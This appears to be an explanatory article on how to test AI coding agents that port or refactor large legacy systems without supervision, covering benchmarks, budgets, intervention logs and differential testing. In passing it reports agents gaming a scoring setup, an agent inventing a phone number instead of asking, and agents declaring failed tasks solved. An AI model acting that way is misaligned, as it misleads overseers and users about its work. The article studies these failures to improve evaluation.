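# Testing whether an AI can maintain and transform a large legacy codebase without human supervision

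## What the test asks and why fixing single bugs does not answer it

In a whole-codebase test, an AI agent receives a large, old, working software system and does one major job on it from start to finish without human help. For example, an insurer's staff might settle claims every day on a fifteen-year-old system of about 400,000 lines of code, running on servers that their maker will soon stop supporting. The insurer gives the agent a copy of everything and tells it to move the system to a new platform and report when it is done. The agent has to find out what the system does, decide what order to move its parts in, catch its own mistakes and judge when the new version is ready to replace the old one.

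The insurer's code is a legacy codebase, meaning the source code of an old system that is still in use but that the people responsible for it no longer fully understand. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it decides it has finished. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a budget and a working environment. The original system is the working software before the agent changes it, and it serves as the standard of correct behaviour. Whoever runs the test scores the result with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. Many of them look for regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and fail after it.

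Most of the money in software goes to work on systems that already exist, and engineers at Google describe software engineering as "programming integrated over time." Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at about 70 percent of what the United States spent on programs in 1977. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a later summary of the same paper, Lehman counted every change after the first version as maintenance, including improvements. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 60 to 80 percent of a system's lifetime cost. These figures measure different things and rest on old data, but both attribute most of the cost to maintenance.

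### Four jobs

The insurer wants a port, which means moving a system to another stack (language, framework, host platform and build tools) while keeping its behaviour the same. A port is hard because nearly every part of the system changes, but users should notice no difference. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a move between two versions of the programming language Scala, from 2.13 to 3, that took a year because some language features had been removed and some libraries were no longer compatible. Changing to a different language can also require a redesign. When Twitter moved key parts of its service from Ruby to Java and Scala, its engineers had to redesign them because much of what Ruby determines while a program runs must be determined beforehand in Java and Scala. The paper also cites an estimate that more than 220 billion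 lines of COBOL, an old business language, are still in production. Many of the companies that own this code consider the work of moving off COBOL and decide against it.

A different job keeps the platform but changes a basic design trade-off. For example, the owner may have once accepted slow updates in return for simple code, and now need fast updates even if the code becomes more complex. This is hard because code throughout the system relies on the old choice. The team behind React, a widely used library for building web pages, faced this problem when its original engine proved too slow for complicated pages with animation. The team completely rewrote the core algorithm, and according to Gu and colleagues, a major part of the challenge was keeping existing applications working on the new one.

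Major new functionality is hard to add because it has to fit into a structure nobody designed for it, and because the request usually omits what any insider would expect. Users of the astronomy library astropy asked for support for a new file format so they could load data from it. Developers who add a format normally write both a reader and a writer. The models researchers tested on this request wrote only the reader.

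The remaining job is to remove technical debt (past shortcuts or outdated choices that make later changes slower or riskier) and duplicated code, which ranges from pasted text to separate routines with the same effect. This is refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. It is hard because passing the tests does not show that the structure has improved. Engineers can also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Their rule of thumb is to move code into a shared routine once it appears for the third time, but a shared routine also gives the next reader one more thing to look up.

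### What is missing from the code

The agent has all 400,000 lines, and they answer nearly every question about what the system does. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, an essay on running agents in codebases older than the team, Osmani (2026) grants that agents infer a great deal from code on their own, but says the repository in such systems is no longer a complete description of behaviour. Other teams' expectations, outside services and the history behind odd-looking passages are all outside the repository.

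Suppose the claims system holds every payment above a certain sum for two days. The delay may be a legal requirement, a fraud check that one manager wanted in 2014, or a workaround for a fault in a bank's interface that the bank has since replaced. An agent can find the delay in the code but not the reason for it, and the engineer who knew has left. If the agent is only porting the system, it can safely keep the delay whatever its origin. But if it has been told to remove technical debt, it needs to know the reason, because an obsolete workaround should go, while removing a legal requirement would break the law.

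Outside users add requirements that the owner never agreed to. Under Hyrum's Law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, if a system has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whatever the documentation promises. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* uses the example of hash tables, which store items at positions computed from their names, so the items come out in an arbitrary order. If the insurer exports its claims in that order and a repair company's program treats the first row as the most urgent, a new platform with a different order will break the program. The insurer will get the complaint even though the agent violated no written requirement.

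The classic account of how systems get into this state comes from Lehman, a computer scientist who began studying IBM's programming process in 1968 and later studied the growth of its operating system OS/360. Over about twenty years he arrived at eight laws of software evolution. They apply to what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world, as opposed to programs whose task a formal specification defines completely. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* states the first law, that a program in use must be continually adapted or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The second is that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to limit the complexity. The sixth is that its functions must keep growing to keep users satisfied, and the seventh is that users will perceive a decline in quality unless somebody maintains the program rigorously. The other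 four describe the organisation more than the code: the process regulates itself, the team's effective rate of work stays roughly constant over the system's life, successive releases contain about the same amount of change, and the process is a feedback system with many loops.

Lehman's reasoning behind the seventh law matters most to the insurer. Because a finite program serves an unbounded world, its builders must build in assumptions about the users, the business and the machine, some of them without noticing. As the world changes, the share of false assumptions grows, and nobody can predict what will happen when the running program relies on one. A faithful port keeps all of these. It may also make some assumptions harmful that were harmless on the old machine, such as the assumption that the overnight calculations always finish before the staff log in.

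Lehman conceded that he had looked at only about five systems, with some twenty data points in the best case, and that intuition had played a strong part in his use of the word "law". Neamtiu, Xie and Chen later tested all eight laws on nine open-source projects with 705 official releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every project. The law of increasing complexity, which people quote when they call old code a mess, therefore has exceptions, and it always included the condition that complexity increases unless people work to control it. Chen and colleagues omit this condition when they cite Lehman as showing that quality inherently degrades under maintenance. A fifteen-year-old system may have been maintained very well, so a tester has to examine the code before assuming that it is tangled.

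The debt metaphor is younger and comes from finance. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program for managers of short-term investments, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Every minute that programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" is interest, and too much of such code makes a program "unmasterable", with each programmer confined to a corner of it. In a later account, quoted in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (2020), he adds that repayment was meant to make the program look as if the team had known all along what it had since learned. The term now also covers plain sloppiness. Cunningham's narrower sense demands more of an agent, because repaying the debt requires knowing what the team learned, and in a legacy codebase much of that knowledge has left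 with the people who had it.

### What an issue-fixing benchmark measures

The best-known test of AI on real code is SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks) of reported faults and feature requests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

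For each task, a model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scorer applies the patch and runs the tests. The issue counts as resolved if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests of older functions, a median of 51 per task, still pass.

In 2023 this was very hard for models. Claude 2, the best model in the original results, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues when a keyword search chose which files it saw, and 4.8 percent when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed. Much of the difficulty was in finding the code to change. By 2026, Chen and colleagues could assume that models performed well on such tasks, and researchers had turned to faults in the benchmark itself.

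The codebases in SWE-bench are about as large as the insurer's, averaging 438,000 lines and 3,010 files. The average reference fix changes only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, or roughly one line in 13,000, though the longest changes 5,888 lines. A typical task is therefore to find a small fault in a large codebase, whereas a port requires changes throughout.

People had also done much of the thinking before the model saw the task. They had noticed the fault, described it, decided it was worth fixing and written a test to check the fix. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained and have better test coverage. An agent working on a legacy codebase can't assume that anyone has done this work, or that the code is well maintained and tested.

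The AI also has to plan over weeks, because the steps of a port have to be done in order and a decision about data formats in the first week constrains all the later work. Single-issue tasks cannot show whether an agent makes such decisions well. Chen and colleagues explain that a brittle fix and a clean one pass the same tests at first, and the difference appears only when the code has to change again. Their benchmark, SWE-CI, therefore makes agents carry a project through up to 20 rounds of changes, over stretches of real history that average 233 days. They ran 20 models under a single harness. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression at some point, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. These results are from early 2026 and cover only Python projects. A second agent also reads the failing tests and writes out what to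 do next, so the agent changing the code is still given its goals.

A port must also be consistent across thousands of files. Gu and colleagues describe a model that, while completing a test, called a function `convert_camel_to_snake` because the test's name suggested it, while the rest of the codebase expected `camel_to_snake`. One such mistake takes a minute to fix, but a port involves thousands of names, formats and conventions that must agree, and some mismatches stay hidden until a rarely used part of the program runs.

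The AI must also choose how to structure the code. Gu and colleagues argue that developers train models mainly for correctness by rewarding them for passing tests, so correct but poor code gets nearly the same reward as good code. They also believed that the models of early 2025 could not plan a design as well as an engineer who foresees how a system will grow. They did not measure this, and the models have changed a great deal since. Their complaint about measurement has held up better. Much of what engineers want from code cannot be checked with automated tests, so a rising score on SWE-bench does not show whether a model's designs are any good.

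Knowing when to stop may be the least tested ability. In SWE-bench, the issue defines the task and a scorer determines whether the agent completed it. The insurer's agent has to decide for itself when the work is done. It also runs into hundreds of small ambiguities. Gu and colleagues observe that models seldom ask for clarification where a developer would, and in an unattended run there is nobody to ask. Their 2025 survey also concluded that migrations often need substantial human oversight and "cannot be done fully autonomously", a claim that a whole-codebase test checks.

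An agent that does small, well-specified tasks reliably could port the insurer's system by doing a thousand of them, but only if somebody first divided the system and wrote the thousand specifications. Lehman asserted, in the 1980 paper that *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* summarises, that engineers can always go on dividing a real-world program until every module is small enough to specify completely. For a legacy codebase, doing so requires the knowledge that is missing. The chance of an error also grows with the number of pieces. If each of 1,000 independent pieces comes out right with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000; at 0.999 it is 37 percent. Real pieces are not independent, and a competent agent tests and corrects its work, so these numbers are not a forecast. They do show how much depends on the agent catching its own errors,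 which requires something to compare its work with. For the insurer, the fullest record of correct behaviour is the old system, which is still running.

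## Choosing the system, the budget and the rule on human help

The tester first chooses an old system that they can run a copy of, so that its behaviour can serve as the standard of correctness. They then set the budget and the rule on what people may do during the run. The tester should record all three choices before the agent starts, because any of them can turn a failure into a pass.

### Which system

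A pass on a system of 8,000 lines is almost no evidence that an agent could handle the insurer's 400,000. In *RepoMod-Bench* (February 2026), a benchmark in which agents rewrite whole projects without seeing the tests, the average pass rate of four agent setups fell from 91.3 percent on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3 percent on projects over 50,000. Newer models would probably do better on both, and large projects may be harder for reasons besides length.

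Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which surveys ten long agent runs, reports that bug fixes began to break existing functions once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines. This suggests that a test of whole-codebase work should use a larger system.

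Line counts don't measure how many parts of a system depend on each other. Forty programs that share a database and pass files to each other are harder to port than one long program of the same total length, because changing a date format in one affects the rest. The tester can count the separately built programs, then the files, tables and messages that connect them. Age matters mainly because it brings problems such as unwritten rules and forgotten workarounds, so the tester may also want to ask whether anyone can still explain the code.

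The most direct evidence on old languages comes from *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), which the company Factory published on April 1, 2026. Of its hundreds of tasks, 46 percent are in COBOL, 32 percent in Java 7 (a version from 2011), 6 percent in BASIC, and about 5 percent each in C89, Fortran and assembly language. The agent gets written instructions and an isolated environment with source files and data. It has to fix a bug, write new functionality or move code to another language, and its work must pass hidden tests.

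Each of twelve pairings of a model with a harness solved between 16.9 and 42.5 percent of the tasks, while the same models scored above 70 percent on a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Agents succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at implementing new functions, and about twice as often at implementing functions as at completing migrations. Forty-four of the tasks were not solved by any model, and 31 of those were in COBOL.

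Tchourakov and colleagues attribute much of this to weak feedback. A failing Java program usually reports where it broke, but a faulty COBOL program often runs to the end and prints a plausible wrong number. In one payroll task, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. In 97 percent of failures, the agent treated the task as solved.

Factory has an interest in these results because it sells a coding agent called Droid. Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026), a results table last updated in April, lists twelve pairings of model and harness. Droid is the harness in seven of them, including the top two. Where the table lists the same model in both Droid and the model developer's own harness, Droid leads by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Outsiders can check little of this, since the public listing, Harbor's *legacy-bench*, has only ten tasks. The write-up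 also contradicts itself by describing agents' ability to fix and write COBOL as near zero while giving the best model 34.8 percent on COBOL tasks. The ranking deserves less trust than the pattern of silent errors, which any tester can look for in their own system.

Silent errors are another reason to choose a system that the agent can build and run. Cognition (2026), another company that sells a coding agent, claims that an agent's virtual machine cannot execute COBOL because the language was designed for mainframes. Legacy-Bench runs COBOL using the free compiler GnuCOBOL, but it only approximates the mainframe's job control, transaction processing and database calls. If the insurer's system relied on those, the tester would need access to a mainframe or have to settle for a narrower claim.

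The test is stricter when outside users depend on the system's output. One Legacy-Bench task settles railway car hire charges and writes its results in records of exactly 52 or 44 bytes, because the receiving systems reject a record that is one byte short. For the insurer's port, the best addition to the test might be a copy of the repair company's import program, which would fail if the port changed an order or width that no specification mentions.

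### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A famous open-source project is free and well documented, but a model has probably trained on its code, its later versions and discussions of its faults, and sometimes on another team's port of it to the same target language, so a good result may be recall. The presence of a test's code or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Kapoor and colleagues write that well-known test sets often leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases, and that agents have found answers online during a test. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, says a laboratory may also buy training tasks that happen to look like a hidden benchmark.

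Private code is the best protection against recall, provided it has never left the company. However, outsiders cannot check the claim, and the model's provider receives the code during the run, so the tester needs a guarantee that the provider will not train on it. Even with private code, the model may have been trained on similar tasks.

Code written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, but such code is not legacy code. The tester can instead set a new job on an old system, such as adding a function that nobody had requested before training ended. This safeguard works only for models whose training ended before the request was made.

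Checking whether the model has memorised the system takes little effort. The tester gives the model a file's name and first lines, with no access to the rest of the code, and asks it to complete the file. If the model reproduces distinctive passages, the system is unsuitable for the test. Failure to reproduce them is weaker evidence that the system is suitable, because a model can benefit from having seen code that it cannot recite. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild programs, includes a screen for memorised programs.

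Invented systems also avoid the problem. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark of rewriting programs in another language, mixes open-source COBOL programs with systems built for the test, and blocks internet access so the agent can't look anything up. But an invented system has no real users, and it lacks code whose reasons were lost when the engineers who wrote it left.

### How much the agent may spend

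The Vals AI results dated October 29, 2026 show that a low cap would constrain the highest-scoring models. The results are from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which Vals AI has since replaced. The top thirteen models all cost more than $5 per program on average. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader, passed 69.83 percent of the hidden tests at $75.83 per program and took 3 hours 20 minutes. The best model that averaged under $5 was Hy4 Preview, in fourteenth place with 47.43 percent. Of the top ten, only GPT-6 Astra averaged less than an hour, at 58 minutes 30 seconds.

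A cap of five dollars or one hour would therefore interrupt most of the strongest models partway through. These figures do not predict the scores under such a cap, since an agent that knows its limit may hurry. But hurrying changes what the test measures. Comparing the old and new systems on ten thousand past claims costs money, so an agent short of money will skip it, and the test will favor agents that spend less over those that check their work.

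Under a dollar cap, results also depend on the provider's prices. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12 percent at $6.51 per program, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.65 percent at $112.97, about 17 times as much. Opus also used nearly 14 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. The tester should report money, tokens and hours together so that readers can see what causes a difference in cost.

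Testers can end up with a short time limit by default. A sample file in Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, a guide to the task format that Legacy-Bench uses, gives the agent 900 seconds. Inspect, a different program for running evaluations, ignores that setting, according to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*. Two testers can therefore run the same task with different time limits without noticing.

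Long runs have had far larger budgets. In the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, an OpenAI model worked on a 35,000-line design tool for about 25 hours at a cost of about $200, and Carlini's compiler took two weeks and cost about $20,000. A browser built by agents at the software company Cursor took a week and cost an estimated $10,000 to $50,000. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode at Epoch AI, described runs of up to about a billion tokens and was very unsure whether more tokens would have solved the hardest tasks. At the compiler's rate of roughly 20 cents per line, the insurer's 400,000 lines would cost about $80,000. Porting differs from writing a compiler, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude, but a $50 cap is clearly far too low.

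Another way to use a larger budget is to add agents. OpenAI offers a mode of GPT-5.6 that runs four agents in parallel by default, using more tokens to get stronger results sooner. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that this mode scored 91.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 88.8 percent for one agent.

The most informative budget is one at which further spending no longer improves the result. To find it, the tester can save a copy of the agent's work at fixed levels of spending, say $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000, and run the hidden tests on each copy afterwards without showing the agent the scores. If the score is still rising at the last level, the result is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more money. The tester should budget separately for time the agent spends waiting. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent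 publish an iPhone app, development and submission cost $25, while checking on Apple's review for ten days cost about $975. An agent that repeatedly checks an overnight calculation could waste its budget in the same way.

### How much people may help

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, since even a weak agent can be left to run alone for a week. The level of help therefore means little without the score. The scale below adapts these levels to a test on legacy code.

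| What people may do during the run | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Direct the work and approve every change | Operator |
| Edit the plan and take over some of the work | Collaborator |
| Comment on the plan and answer questions | Consultant |
| Clear obstacles that the tester listed in advance | Approver |
| Watch, with no contact between instruction and delivery | Observer |

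The approver level needs a precise definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a person stepping in when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) defines it as a person giving approval in specified risky situations. Under the first definition, a person could solve the hardest problem in the port and the run would still count as approver level. A tester should use the second definition and list the situations that require approval.

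The iPhone experiment, run with Claude Opus 4.6, shows that human interventions are hard to classify even for a simple app. People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules, their own requirement for approval before release, and a crash of the harness, though they noted that how to classify the crash was a judgement call. They counted the fifth against the agent because it had lost track of login details it already had.

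The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking anyone. The researchers had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to make up the number. A no-contact test creates the same incentive to make up missing information. The tester can reduce this incentive by giving the agent a file for open questions and assumptions, which nobody answers until delivery, and by scoring declared assumptions higher than hidden ones.

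A person can also help before the run, which a rule about contact during the run does not cover. For example, an instruction to port the database first, then payments, then reports sets the order of the work, and the test is partly meant to show whether the AI can work that out itself. In another experiment from the survey, researchers asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the scoring when left alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

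Prepared tests can contribute even more. An engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to rebuild most of the web framework Next.js in about a week for $1,100. Critics pointed out that the project relied heavily on existing test suites. The insurer has no such suite, so if people write one for the agent, the report should include their hours.

Tuning a harness to the task is also human work. Factory's Droid forces the agent to compile and run its code before submitting it, and Tchourakov and colleagues say this caught errors on three tasks where Google's harness let the model report success without testing. R&D World lists scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 that differ by almost four points between OpenAI's report and Anthropic's harness. Dry runs are still sensible (Kapoor and colleagues did two), but the tester should do them on another system and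 then freeze the harness.

Restarts and repeated runs can hide failures. Restarting a crashed machine from its last saved state is fair if the tester records it. Restarting because the agent has taken a wrong turn removes a failure from the record, and so does picking the best of several runs. Terminal-Bench lists five attempts per task for GPT-5.5, which repaired a damaged database log in one of its five attempts and chose the best chess move in three of five. Anyone who reported only the best attempt would count both tasks as solved. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. The tester should publish every run or state in advance which run will count.

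### A log of every intervention

In the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues ask evaluators to specify what help they allow and how much. In the paper, they add that evaluators should record when, why and how people step in. A log for a legacy codebase also needs a saved copy of the work before each intervention and the exact words exchanged. Here is an invented entry from the insurer's port, which the tester had planned as a no-contact run.

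| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4; day 3, 51 hours into the run |
| Who started it | The agent |
| Question | "May I drop the two-day hold on large payments?" |
| Exact reply | "No. Keep it." |
| Who replied, and time spent | Claims manager, 6 minutes |
| Saved copy before the reply | Copy 212 |
| Kind of help | Decision about behaviour |
| Could the agent have managed alone? | Yes; a port keeps existing behaviour |
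| Parts affected | Payments, overnight calculations |
| Effect on the claim | The run moves from observer to consultant level |

The reply may have prevented a serious regression, even if the manager considers six minutes negligible. To find out, the tester starts several new runs from copy 212 and tells the agent each time that no answer is available. If the agent keeps the hold in every run, the reply probably made little difference to the hold itself. If it drops the hold in some, the tester reports how often, and the original run cannot support a claim that the agent ported the payments without help.

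## Recording what the old system does before anything changes

The hidden tests for the insurer's port need expected answers, and the insurer has no specification to take them from. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called evaluating a result the ugliest problem in testing, because software complex enough to need heavy testing is too complex for anyone to work out the right output beforehand. The insurer can avoid most of this problem because the old system still runs and produces an answer for any input. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, defined correct behaviour in old code as whatever the code did yesterday, and he treats fixing wrong answers as a separate job.

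### Five ways to collect the answers

A characterisation test records the present output of a piece of code as the expected output. ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's recipe: run the code, write an expectation that is sure to fail, read the real output in the failure message, and make that the new expectation. The first failure shows that the test can fail, which matters because it is easy to write one that can't. Suppose the tester enters a $12,000 storm claim and "expects" a payment of zero. The test fails and reports $11,500, payable in two days, so the tester makes that the expected result. The test will now fail if someone changes the two-day hold, even though nobody knows why the hold exists.

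Feathers advises recording at a narrow interface that every effect of the code behind it must pass through. In a port to another language, the inner functions may not survive, so the practical place to record is the outer boundary. *RepoMod-Bench* runs the same tests on both versions through command lines and web requests, so it leaves out graphical programs and libraries tied to one language. Each test also has to start from a known state. If one test leaves a claim in the database, the next may fail for reasons unrelated to the port.

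Recording a system's existing behaviour as tests scales well. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) recorded 130,118 checks from the original versions of 20 open-source projects, an average of 6,506 per project. One check tests whether visiting `/` in a small web application leads to `/#/`. Ports by four different models passed the other 21,768 checks but failed this one, an error that would have broken every saved bookmark. These characterisation tests do not, however, cover inputs that nobody thought to record.

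A differential test gives the original and the changed system the same input and compares what they do. Because the original supplies the expected answers, the tester can generate millions of inputs. McKeeman, who tested C compilers this way at the computer maker DIGITAL, described it as using computer time to save human effort and thought it was suited to replacing old software. Most of the work was in generating good inputs. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, and he described seven levels of input quality, ending with programs that resembled real ones. A generator for the insurer would likewise have to produce valid policies with plausible dates and damage. Settings are inputs too. In McKeeman's first test with generated compiler options, one compiler could not compile its own header files.

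Systems that give the same answer can all be wrong. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) discusses cases in which every compiler in the comparison makes the same mistake. A port that repeats the original's mistake counts as preserving its behaviour, but the tester cannot conclude from the matching results that the insurer pays the correct amounts.

In a property-based test, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program searches for inputs that break it. For the insurer, a payment should never exceed the policy limit, and processing two unrelated claims in the opposite order should not change either payment. Such rules are most useful when the agent adds new functionality, because the original system has no output to compare against. The tests catch only violations of the stated rules, so a system that paid every customer nothing would still pass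 the policy limit test. The tester should check each rule on the original system first. If the original breaks a rule, the tester has either found an old bug or misunderstood the business.

Replay uses requests from real users. Feathers suggested intercepting the calls inside a running program, logging the results, and running the program again after a change to see whether the results differ. The insurer could record a month of requests, restore the database to its state at the start of that month, set the clock back and send the requests to the new system in their original order. It would need stand-ins for the bank and the mail server, or the replay would pay a month of claims twice. Replay exercises each function about as often as people use it, so a recording made in June contains no year-end statements.

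The old and new systems can show the same screens while storing different data, so the tester also compares the databases and files they leave behind. Hong and colleagues found that one agent's port of the SQLite database to a new platform left behind, under certain settings, a temporary file that the original deletes. A comparison of stored data has to skip values that change on every run, such as creation times, so it misses real errors in those values. If the port changes the layout of the data, the tester must translate one layout into the other, and a mistake in that translation can hide a mistake in the port.

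### Timing, tolerances and useful bugs

The tester should also record how long the original system takes to run, on ordinary days and on the busiest ones, because these comparisons don't otherwise cover speed. The new system might calculate every payment correctly and still not finish its overnight run before the staff log in.

Concurrency problems arise when two things happen at once, for example when two clerks approve the same claim within a few milliseconds. Replaying requests one at a time never produces this situation, so the tester has to send overlapping requests many times. The original system may give either clerk priority, so the test should check a rule, such as that only one payment goes out. To test failure handling, the tester deliberately causes the same faults in both systems, by cutting the database connection halfway through a payment, filling the disk or returning a garbled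 reply from the bank.

A test that compares numerical results needs a rule for how much they may differ. In most languages (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. A port that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore differ from the original without containing a mistake. McKeeman had his test programs print only a few significant digits to avoid such differences. This is reasonable for a physical simulation but not for the insurer, whose payments have to match to the cent. A tolerance of 1 percent would accept a $100 error on a $10,000 claim. One way to choose a tolerance for scientific code is to run the original on two machines, or with two compiler settings, and measure how much the results differ.

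Faithful recording also preserves bugs, and users may depend on some of them. The developer who runs the programming site Code With Andrea used agents to move more than 400 pages to a new site generator, and had a written list of behaviour to preserve. He found a link whose label did not match its destination. An agent told to preserve the site would have kept the mismatch, so he had to decide whether it belonged on the list. For an unattended port, the simplest rule is to keep every old bug and have the agent report the ones it notices. The tester should write down any exceptions before the run, since an agent can't be at fault for keeping a bug it was told to keep.

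### A simulator with no tests

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes a real port that began without any tests. Mistral published this account of its own work on September 9, and it sells the models and services involved. The customer, a European energy operator, had a 300,000-line reservoir simulator written in Fortran 77, a version of the language standardised in 1977. Its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments. The first stage moved 40,000 lines, or about 13 percent, to C++.

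The old Fortran code kept its data in memory shared by the whole program, while the new C++ code passes data between separate parts, so nobody could check the port line by line. Mistral instead compared the values the two versions computed. Agents modified the Fortran program to save its state at chosen points, including intermediate results that the customer's reservoir engineers had marked as critical. A test program loaded the saved values into the C++ version and checked that each ported part reproduced them. In Mistral's example, the Fortran program saves a gas density of 42.71834, which becomes the expected answer for the new routine. Checking intermediate values, unlike checking only the final result, also helps locate errors.

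Mistral says that "agreement" meant numerical equality, but gives neither a tolerance nor the number of saved points. Readers therefore cannot tell how many runs the comparison covered or whether any of them were unusual.

Mistral first let one agent per subroutine translate on its own for a week. The result worked, but it was essentially Fortran written in C++. A second attempt, with agents in the roles of planner, coder, tester and reviewer, produced better code until the agents got stuck on bugs with nobody to help. In the version Mistral kept, a person ran the agents on one module of up to about 10,000 lines at a time, a reservoir engineer reviewed the design, and people reviewed the code and requested changes before accepting it. That is close to the operator level on the scale of human help. The project is good evidence that a tester can build a standard of correctness for a system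 with no tests, as long as the system runs. Mistral notes that this simulator was self-contained, which the insurer's system is not.

### Checking the checks

The tests should run on the original system first, and RepoMod-Bench and SWE Refactor Bench both require it to pass every one. A failure at this stage usually means a test depends on the date, a random number or something left over from another test. A perfect score is only a minimum, because the original would also pass a suite that checks nothing.

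Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. As McKeeman points out, code that did not run was not tested. Testers can use coverage to see where to add inputs, but a test can run a line without checking its effect. For example, a test that processes a large claim and compares only the amount covers the code for the two-day hold, but it would still pass if the hold disappeared.

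Mutation testing finds gaps in tests by adding faults to the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as "greater than" in place of "at least" or a missing line, and runs the tests on each copy. If the tests still pass, they have missed the fault. The ploeh blog describes doing this by hand for a test with three expectations in a restaurant booking system. Breaking the program in three ways, one at a time, made the right expectation fail each time.

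Suppose the tester plants 500 faults in the insurer's payment code and the hidden tests catch 430. The score is 86 percent, but the 70 missed faults are more useful than the score because all but a few with no observable effect point to behaviour that the port could lose unnoticed. If one run of the tests takes 20 minutes, testing all 500 faults takes about 167 hours of machine time, so on a large system the tester would plant faults in only a sample of the code. Standard tools plant small slips, but a port is more likely to round differently, sort names in another order or leave out a rule entirely, so the tester should plant some faults of these kinds too.

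### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the tester draws n inputs at random from real use and the old and new systems agree on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, because a higher rate would make full agreement even less likely. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials in which no patient is harmed. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof of safety.

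| Random inputs, all in agreement | Upper bound on disagreement | Wrong answers a day at one million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 6,506 | 0.046% | about 460 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

SWE Refactor Bench averages 6,506 checks per project. A perfect score on that many inputs is thus compatible with up to about 460 wrong answers a day. The true number may be zero, but the tester cannot establish that from the sample. Lowering the bound to one a day takes three million inputs, or three full days of traffic, which is a strong argument for replay. A single disagreement among the 6,506 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or about 730 wrong answers a day.

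The bound holds only when the trials are independent and have two possible outcomes and a constant probability, conditions listed in O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Most test suites do not meet them. A hundred checks of the same date routine will probably pass or fail together, so they provide little more information than one. Hand-chosen checks are also not a random sample, because engineers pick the inputs that come to mind, and these are often the ones the porting agent considered too.

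In SWE Refactor Bench, the web application with the bookmark error has 2,261 lines of code and 21,769 checks, while GraphHopper, a route planner, has 94,766 lines and 113 checks. Applying the rule anyway would give bounds of 0.014 percent for the web application and 2.7 percent for GraphHopper. That difference reflects how easy it was to produce checks for each project, not how often a port would fail in use. The figure of 460 therefore applies only to a random sample of that size, which excludes Hong and colleagues' own ports.

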